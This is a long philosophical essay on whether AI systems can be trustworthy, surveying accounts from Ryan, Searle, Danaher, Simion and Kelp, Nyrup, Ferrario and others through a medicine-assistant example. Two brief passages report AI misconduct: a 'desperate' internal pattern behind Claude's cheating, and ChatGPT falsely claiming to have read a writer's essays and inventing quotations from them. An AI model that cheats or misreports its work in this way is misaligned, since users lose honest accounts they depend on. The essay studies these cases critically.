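Tavani excuses the robot because it could not have done otherwise, but the same reasoning casts doubt on human betrayal if people's choices are fully determined by their brains and circumstances. Many philosophers avoid this result by holding that people are responsible when they act on their own reasons, even if those reasons have causes. A critic of AI who agrees must explain why the robot's reasons are not its own. In *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, Donati (2024) attributes one explanation to Fabio Fossa, which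 is that people can set their own purposes and choose between them, but designers fix a machine's purposes, so its failures are only failures to function.

Donati thought this puts AI too close to bookshelves. A self-driving car may have to weigh the safety of its passengers against that of pedestrians, which a bookshelf never has to do. A landmine can also kill, but it does not assess the situation first. She placed artificial agents somewhere between people and objects and left the details open. Her examples show that what AI does can matter morally. Fossa could accept this and still deny that the car is to blame.

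### "Conceptual nonsense"

The best-known attack on the phrase "trustworthy AI" came from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the expert group's 52 members. In a 2019 newspaper article, extracts of which appear in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the idea "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He also described the guidelines as a compromise he was not proud of, but still the best in the world on the subject.

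Metzinger supported this by pointing out that an unethical company or government could use good, robust AI to behave unethically more effectively. That is a reason not to infer anything about a company from the quality of its product, but it does not show that calling the product "trustworthy" makes no sense. That claim needs an argument like Ryan's to support it.

In *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, Freiman (2022) separated this claim from Metzinger's complaint about the politics of the guidelines. Metzinger also thought that industry had invented the story of trustworthy AI as marketing, and that ethical debate was serving as decoration for an investment strategy. Whether he is right about the marketing doesn't depend on whether machines can be trustworthy.

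If he was right about the concept, calling an AI system untrustworthy would be as much a mistake as calling it trustworthy. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, compared the supposed mistake to giving colours to numbers. The conclusion is surprisingly strong, because if the assistant invented a dose and the man's daughter called it untrustworthy, she would have to withdraw the word and say "unreliable".

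The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, reached the similar conclusion that nobody can trust AI, but for a different reason. She argued that trust holds between peers, one of whom believes the other's promises without being certain what the other will do. In her view, AI is a set of techniques for developing software, so only other techniques could be its peers, and they do not trust anything.

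This argument has two weak points. First, people can trust those who are not their equals, as infants trust their parents and patients trust their surgeons. Bryson may have meant only that both parties must be people, but that is the claim her opponents dispute. Second, the man depends on a particular device rather than a set of techniques, and the device has properties of its own, just as a bridge has a strength that "civil engineering" does not.

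Her other argument, about accountability, is stronger. She thought that nobody should need to trust AI, because developers can build it so that others can see how likely it is to perform its task and who is at fault if it fails. She wrote that when driverless cars killed people, the world learned within a week what the car had perceived and why it acted as it did. People in banks and governments have brains that are much harder to inspect, yet societies still hold them to account by keeping records. She wanted the same for software, with companies liable unless they could prove they had taken due care. If the law treated AI systems as responsible in their own right, they would become "the ultimate shell company" for owners to hide behind.

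Accountability of this kind reduces the need to trust the machine, but the man still has to trust someone. He cannot read the assistant's logs at eight in the morning, so he has to hope that someone competent does. This moves his trust to the company and its regulators, where Bryson thought it belonged. The same is true whether or not machines feel anything, because a careless company could use even a machine with rich feelings as a scapegoat.

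### When a simulation is the real thing

Ryan, Fossa and others describe AI as imitating what trustworthy people do. It takes a further step to conclude that AI's trustworthiness is not real. The American philosopher John Searle examined a similar step in 1980, in an argument about whether computers can understand language.

Searle imagined himself in a room, following rules written in English for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions and get back such good answers that they take him for a Chinese speaker, though he understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a language program is in the same position, because it responds to the shapes of symbols and not to their meanings. He rejected the view that a good enough simulation of understanding would understand, on the grounds that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave us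 drenched or a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood, and he said the same of simulated love and pain.

A common reply is that some simulations produce the real thing. A program that simulates a clerk adding up a column of figures produces a real total, and one that simulates a chess player can win a real game.

Searle rejected this even for arithmetic. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains, on the view he favoured a computer's calculation is also only "as-if" calculation. The machine prints "4" without knowing that it means four, and people supply the meaning. This answer makes the reply more precise without defeating it, because the correct total is still enough for anyone who does not also need the machine to *understand* addition.

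Whether a simulation is the real thing depends on whether it reproduces the features that define that thing. A weather model doesn't produce a storm, because a storm has to make things wet and the model only calculates where the water would go. A sum only has to match the figures being added, so a program can produce a real one.

Trustworthiness can resemble either of them. If we define it by experience, as Potter's theory partly does, a trustworthy adviser must feel concern. An assistant that models concern without feeling any is then like the weather model. It may describe concern accurately and predict what concerned people do, but it lacks the feeling that the definition requires.

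If we instead define trustworthiness by conduct, such as keeping commitments or giving advice sound enough for the stakes, the assistant is more like the adding machine. If it tells the man to skip the missed tablet, he really skips it, with real consequences for his health. The advice would be simulated only if the patient were too, as when developers test the assistant by asking what an invented patient should do. One can still doubt whether the assistant can make commitments.

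A definition by motive falls between the two, because "motive" is ambiguous. It may mean whatever state leads someone to protect another person's interests and to adjust when those interests change. A program that had such a state and acted on it would have a motive, not just a copy of one. If a motive must also be felt, the storm comparison applies again. Even on the first meaning, a program can represent a motive without having it, as a novelist can write a loving character while feeling irritable. Telling the difference would require finding out whether the state governs what the system does, including when it isn't writing about love or concern.

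The words "only acts as though" can also mislead by suggesting a confidence trickster. A trickster who acts trustworthy is dangerous because he intends to stop once he has the money. He is pretending partly about what he will do later, so his later conduct reveals the deception. A machine that feels nothing need not have such a plan. It could do everything that a trustworthy adviser does for as long as anyone depends on it. A person might reasonably mind its lack of feeling, as Kirton's account of attachment suggests, but that is a different complaint from the one we have against the trickster.

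### Conduct as evidence of mind

Another objection to the argument that machines merely imitate trustworthiness is that we cannot directly observe other people's feelings either. A man infers his pharmacist's concern for him from what she says and does. If an AI assistant says and does the same things, it seems he should, to be consistent, infer that it is concerned too.

The philosopher John Danaher defends a principle of this kind, which he calls ethical behaviourism. He argues that if a robot consistently behaves like beings that we already agree have moral status, we should grant it that status too. Because we cannot observe anyone's feelings directly, he says, behaviour has to be sufficient evidence for robots, as it is for people. He does not claim that minds are nothing but behaviour.

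Searle had already answered a version of this objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he said the issue was what he was attributing to others when he said they have minds, not how he knew that they have them. He argued that a program could produce the same output without the mental state, so the state must be more than the output. His critics replied that this leaves the question of evidence unanswered. If aliens landed and talked with us, we would not wait for a post-mortem before deciding that they understood us.

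Philosophers have made the point more precise by imagining zombies, creatures that look and behave exactly like people but have no conscious experience. If the pharmacist were a zombie, none of her customers could tell. Natural selection could not have favored conscious people over zombies, because predators and mates would respond to both in the same way. She would be just as trustworthy as before if trustworthiness is defined by conduct, but if it requires felt concern, every customer who trusted her would be making a mistake that no one could ever discover. Some people will find that absurd, while others will think it shows how much more than good service they want from those they trust.

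Danaher's principle is harder to apply to language models than to aliens. Searle accepted that it would be reasonable to attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like a human, but only until we learned how it worked. Behaviour is weaker evidence of a mind if something else would explain it equally well. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do sums by tapping a hoof, until investigators found that he was picking up unconscious cues from his trainer. Training on human writing could similarly explain a model's sympathetic sentences, even if the model feels no sympathy.

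A behaviourist could answer that every mind has a mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Ray Kurzweil applied Searle's reasoning to the brain. Neurotransmitters are meaningless in themselves, so by the same argument people would understand nothing either. This reply works against the claim that having a mechanism rules out having a mind. But it doesn't make the assistant's words of concern good evidence of real concern, because training on human text would produce those particular words anyway. Conduct that nobody had described to the model or rewarded would be less open to this doubt.

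Danaher's principle also needs adjusting before it can apply to trust. He developed it to decide how we should treat robots, where the worse mistake may be to deny moral status to something that can suffer. With trust, a mistake harms the person relying on the machine. If the man wrongly believes the assistant cares about him, he may skip the call to his daughter because he expects the assistant to notice that he sounds confused. A generous standard of evidence that makes sense for moral status can therefore be reckless for trust.

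### Feeling nothing and not being able to tell

Ryan stated as a fact that AI has no conscious feelings. A more cautious critic would say that nobody can tell whether it does. Both claims count against trusting a machine for its kindness, so they are easy to confuse, but they support different conclusions.

If the assistant feels nothing, and trustworthiness requires feeling, then it isn't trustworthy. If we cannot tell whether it feels anything, we can conclude only that nobody can justifiably say it is trustworthy in that sense. The man's trust might not be *misplaced*, the word Ryan borrowed from O'Neill, but it would be unjustified. It also becomes much harder to argue that calling a machine trustworthy is nonsense, because we can sensibly wonder whether a machine feels something, as we cannot with whether the number seven is blue.

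Giubilini was pessimistic about settling the matter. He observed that we call people conscious and autonomous without needing definitions, but that we would need definitions to decide whether AI is either, and he expected that we would never agree on them. On this view, the uncertainty comes partly from the concepts and would remain even if we fully understood how the machine works.

Recent research has made the flat denial harder to defend in one respect, because a critic can no longer say that nothing behind a language model's emotional words resembles an emotion in its effects. Anthropic found emotion patterns in Claude that help to cause its behaviour. The model acquired them in training, so they are unlike the scripted reactions that Ryan described.

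A system can have emotion-like states without having any that favour the person it is talking to, so finding such states is not evidence of goodwill. Some, like the "desperate" pattern behind Claude's cheating, may make the system less dependable. To satisfy the affective account, researchers would need to find something closer to concern for the user and show that it responds to being relied on.

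The research also does not settle whether the model feels anything, since a state can influence behaviour unconsciously. Whether such influence is evidence of feeling depends on one's theory of which physical or computational states are conscious. If the right functions are sufficient for consciousness, the functions of fear that Goldenberg and Gross found missing matter a great deal. Those who think, like Searle, that consciousness depends on the biology of the brain would not be persuaded that the model feels fear even if it had all of those functions.

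### Quasi-trust and the case for keeping the word

Others reply to Ryan by accepting that machines lack feelings but arguing that we can still speak of trusting them. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh proposed that we can have "virtual trust" or "quasi-trust" in robots. Robots may not meet the criteria for trust between people, but they appear to us as something like another person, and we respond to that appearance. In his view, this trust depends on the robot's role in the user's social life rather than on what is inside it.

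Ryan answered that quasi-trust is just misplaced trust, which may deceive people about what AI can do and help companies to avoid responsibility. He and Coeckelbergh disagree less than it seems, because Coeckelbergh described how people come to relate to machines, and Ryan could accept that description while denying that people *ought* to relate to them that way. *Should we Trust Social Robots?* (2025) combines the two positions. People can develop something like interpersonal trust in a robot that cannot be trustworthy, which the paper calls "trust without trustworthiness". It concludes that for now we should not trust social robots, because they could do harm and it might be unclear who should make amends.

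Coeckelbergh also belonged to the European expert group, and he and Metzinger later complained that its few ethicists had served as a fig leaf. An article in Tagesspiegel Background, *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, suggests one way to hold both attitudes. It says there are fundamental problems with calling a technology, rather than its users, trustworthy, but praises the European Commission for continuing to emphasise trustworthiness.

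Zanotti and colleagues defended the use of "trustworthy" for AI. They granted that current AI has no motives, goodwill or moral obligations. The term is useless for AI if trustworthiness requires these, as Ryan held, but it adds nothing to "reliable" if trustworthiness requires only good performance. They thought it should cover ethical features that a measure of performance leaves out. The European guidelines, for example, rest on respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, and accuracy comes under only one of their seven practical requirements.

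Their main example is software that detects skin cancer. Such a program may do as well as doctors in testing but significantly worse on dark skin, because its training images included too few patients with dark skin. It may also be too opaque for anyone to reconstruct how it reached a wrong diagnosis. They conclude that patients need more than reliability.

A program that often misses cancers on dark skin is unreliable for those patients, whatever its average score. A careful test would show this without using the word "trustworthy", so the point about dark skin is less decisive than it seems. Opacity and respect for autonomy support the argument better, because a program could be right equally often for every group and still give patients no explanation, or pressure them into treatment they don't want.

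To avoid the charge of nonsense, Zanotti and colleagues treated trust in people and trust in AI as two notions with a common core. Both require reliability and something ethical in addition, and both offer some assurance to a person who is vulnerable. Someone climbing a rickety ladder while a colleague holds it cannot be certain of staying up, but the colleague is morally obliged not to let go on purpose. With AI, ethical constraints built into the system are supposed to provide a similar assurance. They did not want to extend the idea to lifts and thermostats, which lack AI's autonomy and do not make decisions as important.

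Giubilini would object that if the word means something different for machines, we have changed the subject and might as well say "rely". The common core partly answers this, since it is what the two uses share. But the assurance has a different source in each case. Jessie is bound by her own obligation, whereas the assistant, on their own assumptions, has none, so it wrongs no one if its constraints fail. The people who chose and tested those constraints may have wronged someone, and they are the people Ryan and Bryson wanted the man to trust.

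## Accounts on which a machine needs no feelings to be trustworthy

Zanotti and colleagues wanted to keep the word "trustworthy" for AI but accepted that a machine has no obligations of its own. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, argue that a machine does have obligations. On their account, it ought to do certain things because of what it is for, much as a heart ought to pump blood, and it is trustworthy if it is strongly disposed to do them, whether or not it feels or intends anything.

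### From functions to obligations

Simion and Kelp were dissatisfied with how both philosophers and policymakers treat trustworthiness. If it depends on goodwill or character, as some philosophers hold, we would have to find out whether a self-driving car has a will before judging whether it is trustworthy, and nobody does that. Policymakers avoid this problem by listing desirable properties, such as safety, fairness and transparency, but they don't explain why those properties belong on the list.

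Their alternative starts from functions, in the sense of what things are for, not the functional states that researchers look for inside language models. A heart is for pumping blood, so there is a right way for it to work, and a heart that beats much too slowly is malfunctioning. It ought to beat faster, even though it doesn't know this. Machines have functions too, so there are also things they ought to do.

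Simion and Kelp hold that an AI system is maximally trustworthy with regard to a task if and only if it has a maximally strong disposition to meet its function-based obligations to perform that task. The closer a system comes to this ideal, the more trustworthy it is. Calling it "trustworthy" without qualification means that it comes close enough to the ideal on every task that matters in the conversation. The threshold for "close enough" also depends on the conversation.

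The conversation therefore determines both which tasks count and how strong the disposition must be. Suppose we could score the medicine assistant's dispositions from 0 to 1, and it got 0.99 for reminders and 0.8 for advice about missed doses. If the man's daughter requires at least 0.95, she is right to call it trustworthy when she is thinking only of reminders, but wrong when she is also thinking of the advice, even though the device is the same. These numbers are only an illustration, because Simion and Kelp do not say how to measure a disposition.

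A machine can get its functions from its design or from its history. Its design function is whatever its designers intended it to do, even if it never succeeds. An etiological function comes from a history of success. People still make knives partly because knives have cut things and this was useful. A blunt knife is therefore a bad knife, even if its maker wanted it blunt. When design and history conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to history, because history reflects what has reliably worked.

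### A cancer program with a bad design

Their main example, which shows why they need this priority, is a program for diagnosing cancer that cannot recognise the most common tumours because its designers left them out of the plan. The program works exactly as designed, but nobody would call it trustworthy.

This is awkward for Hawley's view that trustworthiness means keeping one's commitments. Programs do not literally commit themselves to anything, so Simion and Kelp consider a version on which a program's design supplies its commitments. On that version, the bad program keeps all its commitments, so it is just as trustworthy as a rival that finds ordinary tumours. Even if a line of code made it crash whenever it encountered an ordinary tumour, crashing would break no commitment, because that line would be part of the design.

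Hawley's answer for people who lack commitments they ought to have was that taking on a role, such as that of a doctor, commits them to taking on further commitments later. The program might likewise be committed to spotting ordinary tumours because it is a cancer-diagnosis program. But if a machine's commitments come from its design, this one would have to come from the design of cancer-diagnosis programs in general, and only particular products have designs. Cancer-diagnosis programs in general do have a history, however. They continue to exist partly because they recognise tumours, so recognising tumours is one of their functions, and the bad program fails to perform it.

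A defender of Hawley could say the commitment belongs to the company that sells the program as a cancer detector. This avoids the problem of bad design, but it requires giving up the idea that the program has commitments of its own.

The account's reliance on history also causes difficulties. The first cancer-diagnosis program had no predecessors whose success could give it a function, so if its design was bad, the account had no grounds for calling it untrustworthy. Simion and Kelp could reply that it belonged to an older and wider kind, such as diagnostic tests. But then someone has to decide which kind a machine belongs to, and that decision can change whether it counts as trustworthy. The medicine assistant could be classed as a medication reminder, a kind that survives because it gets people to take their tablets, but it could equally be classed as a companion device, a kind that survives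 because people like talking to it.

### Whether a function can oblige

In *The Trustworthiness of AI*, Choi questioned whether having a function creates an obligation. He imagined a bioengineer who creates a woman whose mind is set on navigating vehicles all her life. She has both kinds of function, since her maker intended her to navigate and she survives because she is good at it. Yet she has no obligation to navigate, and Choi argued that the same is true of the software in a satnav.

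He tried to supply the missing step himself. If the software has a positive attitude towards navigating well, that would make navigating rational for it, not obligatory. Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot must protect its own existence would help only if robots really had such a duty and could not survive without working. Some virtue ethicists hold that people ought to exercise their core capacities in order to live well, but Simion and Kelp can hardly use this idea after doubting that machines have virtues.

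Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, replied that a thing is not obliged to fulfil its function in all circumstances. A satnav ought to guide drivers only when it is working normally in normal conditions, so one that nobody installs, or that sits in a car nobody drives, has breached no obligation. This clarification is sensible, but it does not answer Choi's example, because the woman could be sitting beside a driver with the map on her knees and still be free to refuse.

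A better reply is to concede that "ought" is weak here. When we say that a heart ought to beat at a certain rate, we do not mean that it owes this to anyone, and the same is true of the satnav. The woman is different because she is a person, and her maker's plans do not settle what her life is for. The account still holds on this reading, but its "obligations" are only standards for working well, and a machine does not wrong anyone by failing to meet them.

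On this account, trustworthiness is close to reliability but not the same. If the assistant's screen lights up the kitchen every morning, the man may rely on it to find his slippers. But the assistant isn't meant to light the kitchen, so in this respect it is reliable but not trustworthy.

Choi also thought the account overlooks machines that do more than they must. If two devices are equally disposed to guide drivers but only one is obliged to, the one with no obligation seems at least as trustworthy. Kelp and Simion answered with an example of two nurseries that have identical records, except that one gives the children a sticker at the end of the week. In their view, parents may prefer the nursery that gives stickers, but it is not more trustworthy. A nursery that serves more fruit instead may well be more trustworthy, but moral and social norms already require nurseries to feed children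 healthily, so it is still only meeting its obligations.

Kelp and Simion's answer works better for nurseries than for machines, because they deny in the same paper that moral norms affect how trustworthy a machine is. Suppose one medicine assistant alerts a man's daughter when he sounds confused, and another, equally good with his tablets, does not. Unless noticing confusion is part of what a medicine assistant is for, Kelp and Simion must call the two equally trustworthy, and many families would disagree.

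### Functions that work against the user

J. Adam Carter raised a different problem, which is that many AI systems have functions other than representing things correctly. A cancer program's function is to represent correctly what is in a scan, but AlphaCode, from Google's DeepMind, is for writing useful code, and YouTube's recommendation system is for keeping people watching. If only the function of representing things correctly creates the obligations that matter, AlphaCode cannot be trustworthy, however good its code. If every function creates them, the YouTube system is maximally trustworthy as long as it keeps people watching, even if it does so by promoting conspiracy theories.

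Rune Nyrup raised similar cases and explained why they are a problem for a theory modelled on simple tools. People keep making knives because knives help those who use them, so a knife that works well serves the person who trusts it. Many AI systems stay in use because they serve somebody else. A recommendation system can make money for its owner by making users addicted or angry. A credit-scoring program can satisfy a bank with high overall accuracy while making more mistakes about a small minority, because those mistakes cost the bank little.

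Counting harm avoidance among a system's functions would not solve this. Nyrup imagined designers who try to make a recommendation system less polarising and succeed only slightly. Their system falls short of one of its design functions. A rival system whose designers never cared about polarisation fulfils all of its functions, so the account would rank the rival as more trustworthy.

Kelp and Simion accepted that every function counts, so they held that the YouTube system is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching but not when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories, which is not among its functions. They defended this view by comparing the system to a gang member who promptly carries out the killings his boss orders. He is a trustworthy gang member, however terrible his actions. Moral norms may require people to use the recommendation system cautiously or not at all, but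 Kelp and Simion held that those norms have no bearing on its trustworthiness.

The comparison leaves out the person doing the trusting. The gang member is trustworthy to his boss, but his intended victim would be foolish to trust him. YouTube's owner can likewise count on the recommendation system, but Carter and Nyrup were worried about the viewer. Kelp and Simion can tell the viewer that the system is not trustworthy about conspiracy theories, but by the same reasoning a toaster isn't either, so their reply is consistent without being a useful warning. The same problem arises for the elderly man. If his assistant counts as a companion device, then on this account it is a trustworthy companion even when it keeps him happily talking through the time when he should take his evening tablets.

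### Obligations from a social role

Nyrup kept the idea that trustworthiness is a disposition to meet one's obligations, but argued that a machine's obligations come from the norms that should govern its role in the social practices it takes part in, allowing for any changes it brings to those practices. A social practice, such as medical diagnosis, is a learned pattern of behaviour that lets people coordinate and hold one another to account. Telling someone their biopsy came back positive is a diagnosis only if the right kind of person says it in the right setting, and that person must have evidence for it. A program takes part in the practice if its output plays the same role as a diagnosis, or if it helps doctors make one.

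The norms that should govern a practice are, roughly, those that would best allow it to serve its social function. Diagnosis guides treatment and helps patients understand their condition well enough to consent. A program that cannot explain its results may be acceptable if the doctors can explain them. If the doctors hand over so much of the thinking that they no longer understand the patient themselves, the program acquires an obligation to explain. Simion and Kelp, who were less demanding, thought that credit-scoring programs should be explainable, so that rejected applicants know what to improve, but that many diagnostic programs need not be, because patients would understand little of the explanation.

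Nyrup's approach suits the medicine assistant. A pharmacist who advises on missed doses should ask what else the customer takes, and should send him to a doctor when unsure. The assistant takes over part of this role and can inherit these obligations without the pharmacist's feelings. Its obligations also depend on who else is involved. It may have to do less if a pharmacist reviews its advice every day than if it advises a man who lives alone and follows whatever it recommends.

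Kelp and Simion doubted that the approach solves the YouTube problem. The social function of a recommendation system may be just to suggest things that people will watch, and it can do this perfectly while promoting conspiracy theories. Nyrup saw that practices can have unjust ends, and suggested defining a social practice as one that benefits everyone or lets people hold each other appropriately accountable. But recommending videos might not count as a social practice under that definition, in which case the system would have no obligations. Nyrup had not worked out the details.

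Another of Kelp and Simion's objections is weaker. They argued that if machines in human-like roles were subject to moral norms, the machines that replaced factory workers would be too, which they found implausible. But we can sensibly say that a welding robot ought not to swing its arm into a bystander if we mean "ought" in the weak sense in which a heart ought to beat, and Kelp and Simion rely on that sense themselves.

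### Betrayal, and trusting a network

Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, kept goodwill as a requirement for trustworthiness and objected that if AI can be trustworthy, it must also be able to betray us, which seems wrong. Kelp and Simion replied that a thing can be trustworthy even when it is not permissible for anyone to trust it. For example, a joker might plant misleading evidence that a trustworthy person is a crook. This is true but does little to answer the objection, because Song needs only one trustworthy machine about which the evidence is not misleading, and there should be plenty if Kelp and Simion's account is right.

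They also suggested that AI can perhaps betray us, because betrayal involves normative expectations and a machine's functions justify such expectations. But a heart also has functions, and a heart attack is a betrayal only figuratively, so a thing doesn't betray us just by failing to work as it should.

Their best answer is that trust may not require the possibility of betrayal. People say that they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old wreck, and anyone whose theory implies that they are all mistaken has to explain why. Believers also trust a God who they think could never betray them, though some of the Psalms complain bitterly of abandonment. If betrayal does not separate trust from reliance, Kelp and Simion need another way to separate them, and they can appeal to the difference between what a thing happens to do and what it is for.

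Song proposed looking beyond the machine to a network that includes its designers, the company and the surrounding social and legal institutions. On this view, a trustworthy AI requires both reliable technology and trustworthy people. The medicine assistant needs no goodwill of its own, because the people in the network can supply it.

Kelp and Simion objected that it is no more plausible for a network to betray us than for a machine. This is unconvincing, because a network contains people, and a manager who hides a fault in the dosing advice has betrayed the man. Their stronger objection is that a network can be unjust even when everyone in it means well and every part works. For example, a team might test the assistant's speech recognition on healthy volunteers and a regulator might accept the results, both in good faith. The assistant then gets the names of their tablets wrong when people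 whose speech is slurred after a stroke use it. Song could call the device unreliable for these users, but not every injustice comes from a faulty part, so she also needs a requirement on the network as a whole. Song, Savulescu and Dunn have since reworked the network account in *Beyond the algorithm* (2026), using a utility analysis with thresholds.

### Communicating reliability instead

Kelp and Simion also argued that we need a theory on which today's AI can be trustworthy, because AI is much better than doctors at diagnosing some cancers and people will suffer if they do not trust it. That is a good reason to persuade patients to use accurate programs, but it supports the theory only if calling the programs trustworthy is the way to persuade them.

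In *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) recommend telling people how reliable AI programs are. They understand trustworthiness as doing the right thing for the right reasons, which requires either feeling the force of moral norms or understanding them as norms. They think today's AI can do neither, and that users would benefit little if it could.

Their example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which child welfare workers use when someone phones to report possible mistreatment. The tool combines hundreds of pieces of data into a score that predicts how likely child welfare services are to be involved in the long term. Above a certain score, an investigation is mandatory. Otherwise a human screener decides whether to investigate, and has to judge whether the score is a good guide. The score may be misleading because it tends to rise with the number of allegations,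 even when they come from parents in a custody battle who keep reporting each other.

Replacing the tool with a morally perfect person would not solve the screener's problem. Good people can misjudge the danger to a child, and the screener could not tell from their goodness whether they had. Emotion would not help much either. If the tool reported that fear had guided its score, the screener would have to find out why. Dorsch and Deroy would rather have it report its confidence and the basis for its score. A score of 18 out of 20 means more at 80% confidence than at 20%. The tool could add that its confidence would drop to 20% without a parent's recent drug charges. Dorsch and Deroy cite a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence information helped people judge when to rely on an AI system.

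One of the measures they suggest cannot do this job. The F1 score combines precision, P, which is the share of a program's warnings that are correct, with recall, R, the share of real cases that it catches:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

Suppose a test contains 100 dangerous combinations of tablets, and the assistant catches 80 of them but also gives 20 false alarms. Both P and R are 80/100, so F1 is 0.8. This score describes the assistant's performance over the whole test, so the man can't tell from it whether tonight's warning is a false alarm. For that he needs an estimate for the individual case, which some methods also provide, including the one behind the Allegheny tool.

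Dorsch and Deroy do see a use for trustworthiness between people. Someone might let their partner cut their hair even though the partner has never cut anyone's, because the partner will be careful out of respect for their feelings. The partner's good character makes up for the lack of a record of skill. Dorsch and Deroy argue that machines do not need good character because developers can train and test them on a task before anyone depends on them.

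This is persuasive for a tool with one job, and they limit their argument to systems trained on data with known right answers. The medicine assistant falls outside that limit. The man may ask about mixing his tablets with a herbal tea that no test covered, and the assistant is then like the partner with the scissors. Its score on earlier tests is little evidence of how well it will answer. A disposition to be careful in unfamiliar cases would help here, whether or not the assistant felt anything.

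They also propose that scientists and policymakers use "trustworthy" only when they mean something more than "reliable". This rule would remove the word from many policy documents, but it does not settle their disagreement with Simion and Kelp, who believe their own use of the word does mean something more.

### Trust as reliance with less checking

Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, redefines trust as a quantity that all reliance has, much as every journey has a speed, rather than a further factor added to reliance. Other things being equal, trust T(m, s) falls as people spend more effort on checking (m) and rises with the gain they expect (s). The expected gain depends partly on how confident they are that the system will succeed. The idea builds on work by Mariarosaria Taddeo and a mathematical model by Loi and colleagues.

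Ferrario gives the example of Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. Bob relies on the system appropriately, following it when it is right and his own judgement when it is wrong. But to do this he rereads the documentation, interrupts colleagues for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface. His colleagues do equally well with much less effort, so they trust the system more. Bob's trust can grow even if hospital rules require him to keep making some checks, because his confidence can rise.

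Checking a system less is not always wise, so Ferrario adds that reliance should be calibrated, meaning based on a correct assessment of what the system can do. A system is trustworthy when its capabilities give people reason to rely on it with little checking. These capabilities include accuracy, safety, robustness and fairness, and none of them requires feeling.

Researchers could test this account more easily than one based on goodwill. Ferrario suggests giving one group of doctors a standard system and another group a version that explains its answers, then following both groups over repeated use. The explanations might lower trust at first, because doctors would spend time exploring them, and raise it later. If the doctors checked less and still caught the system's errors, the explanations would have helped. Ferrario acknowledges that nobody has yet systematically validated the model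 and it needs a better account of how people estimate the chance of success.

It also groups very different people together. The elderly man may check nothing because he has good evidence that the assistant is sound, because he is tired, or because he can no longer read the leaflet in the box. Calibration distinguishes the first case from the second. It fits the third less well, since a man who anxiously follows the assistant's advice because he has no alternative hardly seems to trust it. The model can count his low confidence against his lack of checking, but it includes no rule for how much weight each should have.

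### The cost of giving up distrust

Accounts based on checking also imply, contrary to Baier, that Kant's neighbours trusted him, since they did not check up on him. The philosopher Juri Viehoff does not think that intuitions about such cases can settle whether only agents can be trusted. Viehoff asks which concept of trust would be best to have. A good one should distinguish trust from reliance, help explain cooperation, make sense of how people feel when trust fails, and allow for distrust.

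Neither a concept of trust reserved for agents nor a wider one is clearly better. The first covers cases in which our trust can motivate someone, the second covers cases in which we stop checking, and it is useful to keep track of both. Feelings of betrayal don't settle the matter either, since a lecturer whose student misses an online appointment feels annoyed but not betrayed, while a violinist whose bow fails during a concert feels something worse than disappointment. Viehoff concludes that either concept would work, provided that people knew which one they were using.

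Ryan feared that people who speak of trusting AI will credit it with responsibilities that belong to companies. Viehoff takes this risk seriously but points out that the narrow concept of trust also has a drawback. If machines cannot be objects of trust, they cannot be objects of distrust either, and we can only decide not to rely on a bad one. That is little help to people who more or less have to use it. Distrust lets them keep their distance and express anger, and it may push designers to do better.

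Whether this benefit outweighs the risk depends on how people would talk and react, which Viehoff admits is hard to predict. Even people who reserve distrust for agents can distrust the company behind a bad machine, and the company is the one that can fix it. The risk also varies by machine. If a doctor calls a tumour detector trustworthy, few patients will conclude that it cares about them. They could more easily conclude this about an assistant that uses their first name and says it is sorry they had a worrying morning.

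## Whether a machine can mean what it says

Suppose the elderly man's assistant misses a morning reminder and then produces three sentences. "You can safely take the tablet now" is an assertion, "I'll remind you again at six" is a promise, and "I'm sorry I missed this morning" is an apology. When people speak, an assertion is sincere if the speaker believes it, a promise if the speaker intends to keep it, and an apology if the speaker regrets what happened. Philosophers call these sincerity conditions.

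A person can perform a speech act without meeting its sincerity condition. A liar still makes an assertion, and someone who insincerely promises to repay a loan still owes the money. Sincerity does not guarantee a good result, since a pharmacist can sincerely recommend the wrong dose. The charge against machines is more basic than insincerity, because if the assistant cannot believe, intend or regret anything, it can neither lie to the man nor be honest with him.

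### Meaning without a speaker's intention

According to an influential view that goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, words mean something on a particular occasion because someone intends to communicate something with them. If chatbots have no such intentions, the assistant's advice only looks like English. Stone and Stojnić (2026) reject this conclusion in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. They argue that social conventions give sentences their meaning, and that even people sometimes say something other than what they have in mind.

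One of their examples is a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg had with ChatGPT in 2025. She wanted help choosing essays to send to a literary agent, and asked whether it was really reading the ones she had linked to. It had not opened them, but it replied, "I am actually reading them—every word", and quoted lines she had never written. We can call the reply false only if its words had their ordinary meaning.

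The man's daughter can therefore call the assistant's advice true or false without deciding whether the assistant has a mind. But Stone and Stojnić set only minimal requirements for meaning, and a sentence can meet them even if nobody vouches for it.

### The teacher who did not believe her own lessons

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that we cannot trust generative AI in the way we trust a person. To deserve that kind of trust, he says, an informant must at least present what it believes to be true. Generative AI has learned to mimic human thought from huge amounts of human writing, but it does not understand the language it produces, so it can neither believe nor disbelieve what it says. In this respect it is more like a thermometer than a liar. He separately argues that generative AI, though generally reliable, does not deserve even the trust we place in objects,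 because its answers could still too easily be wrong.

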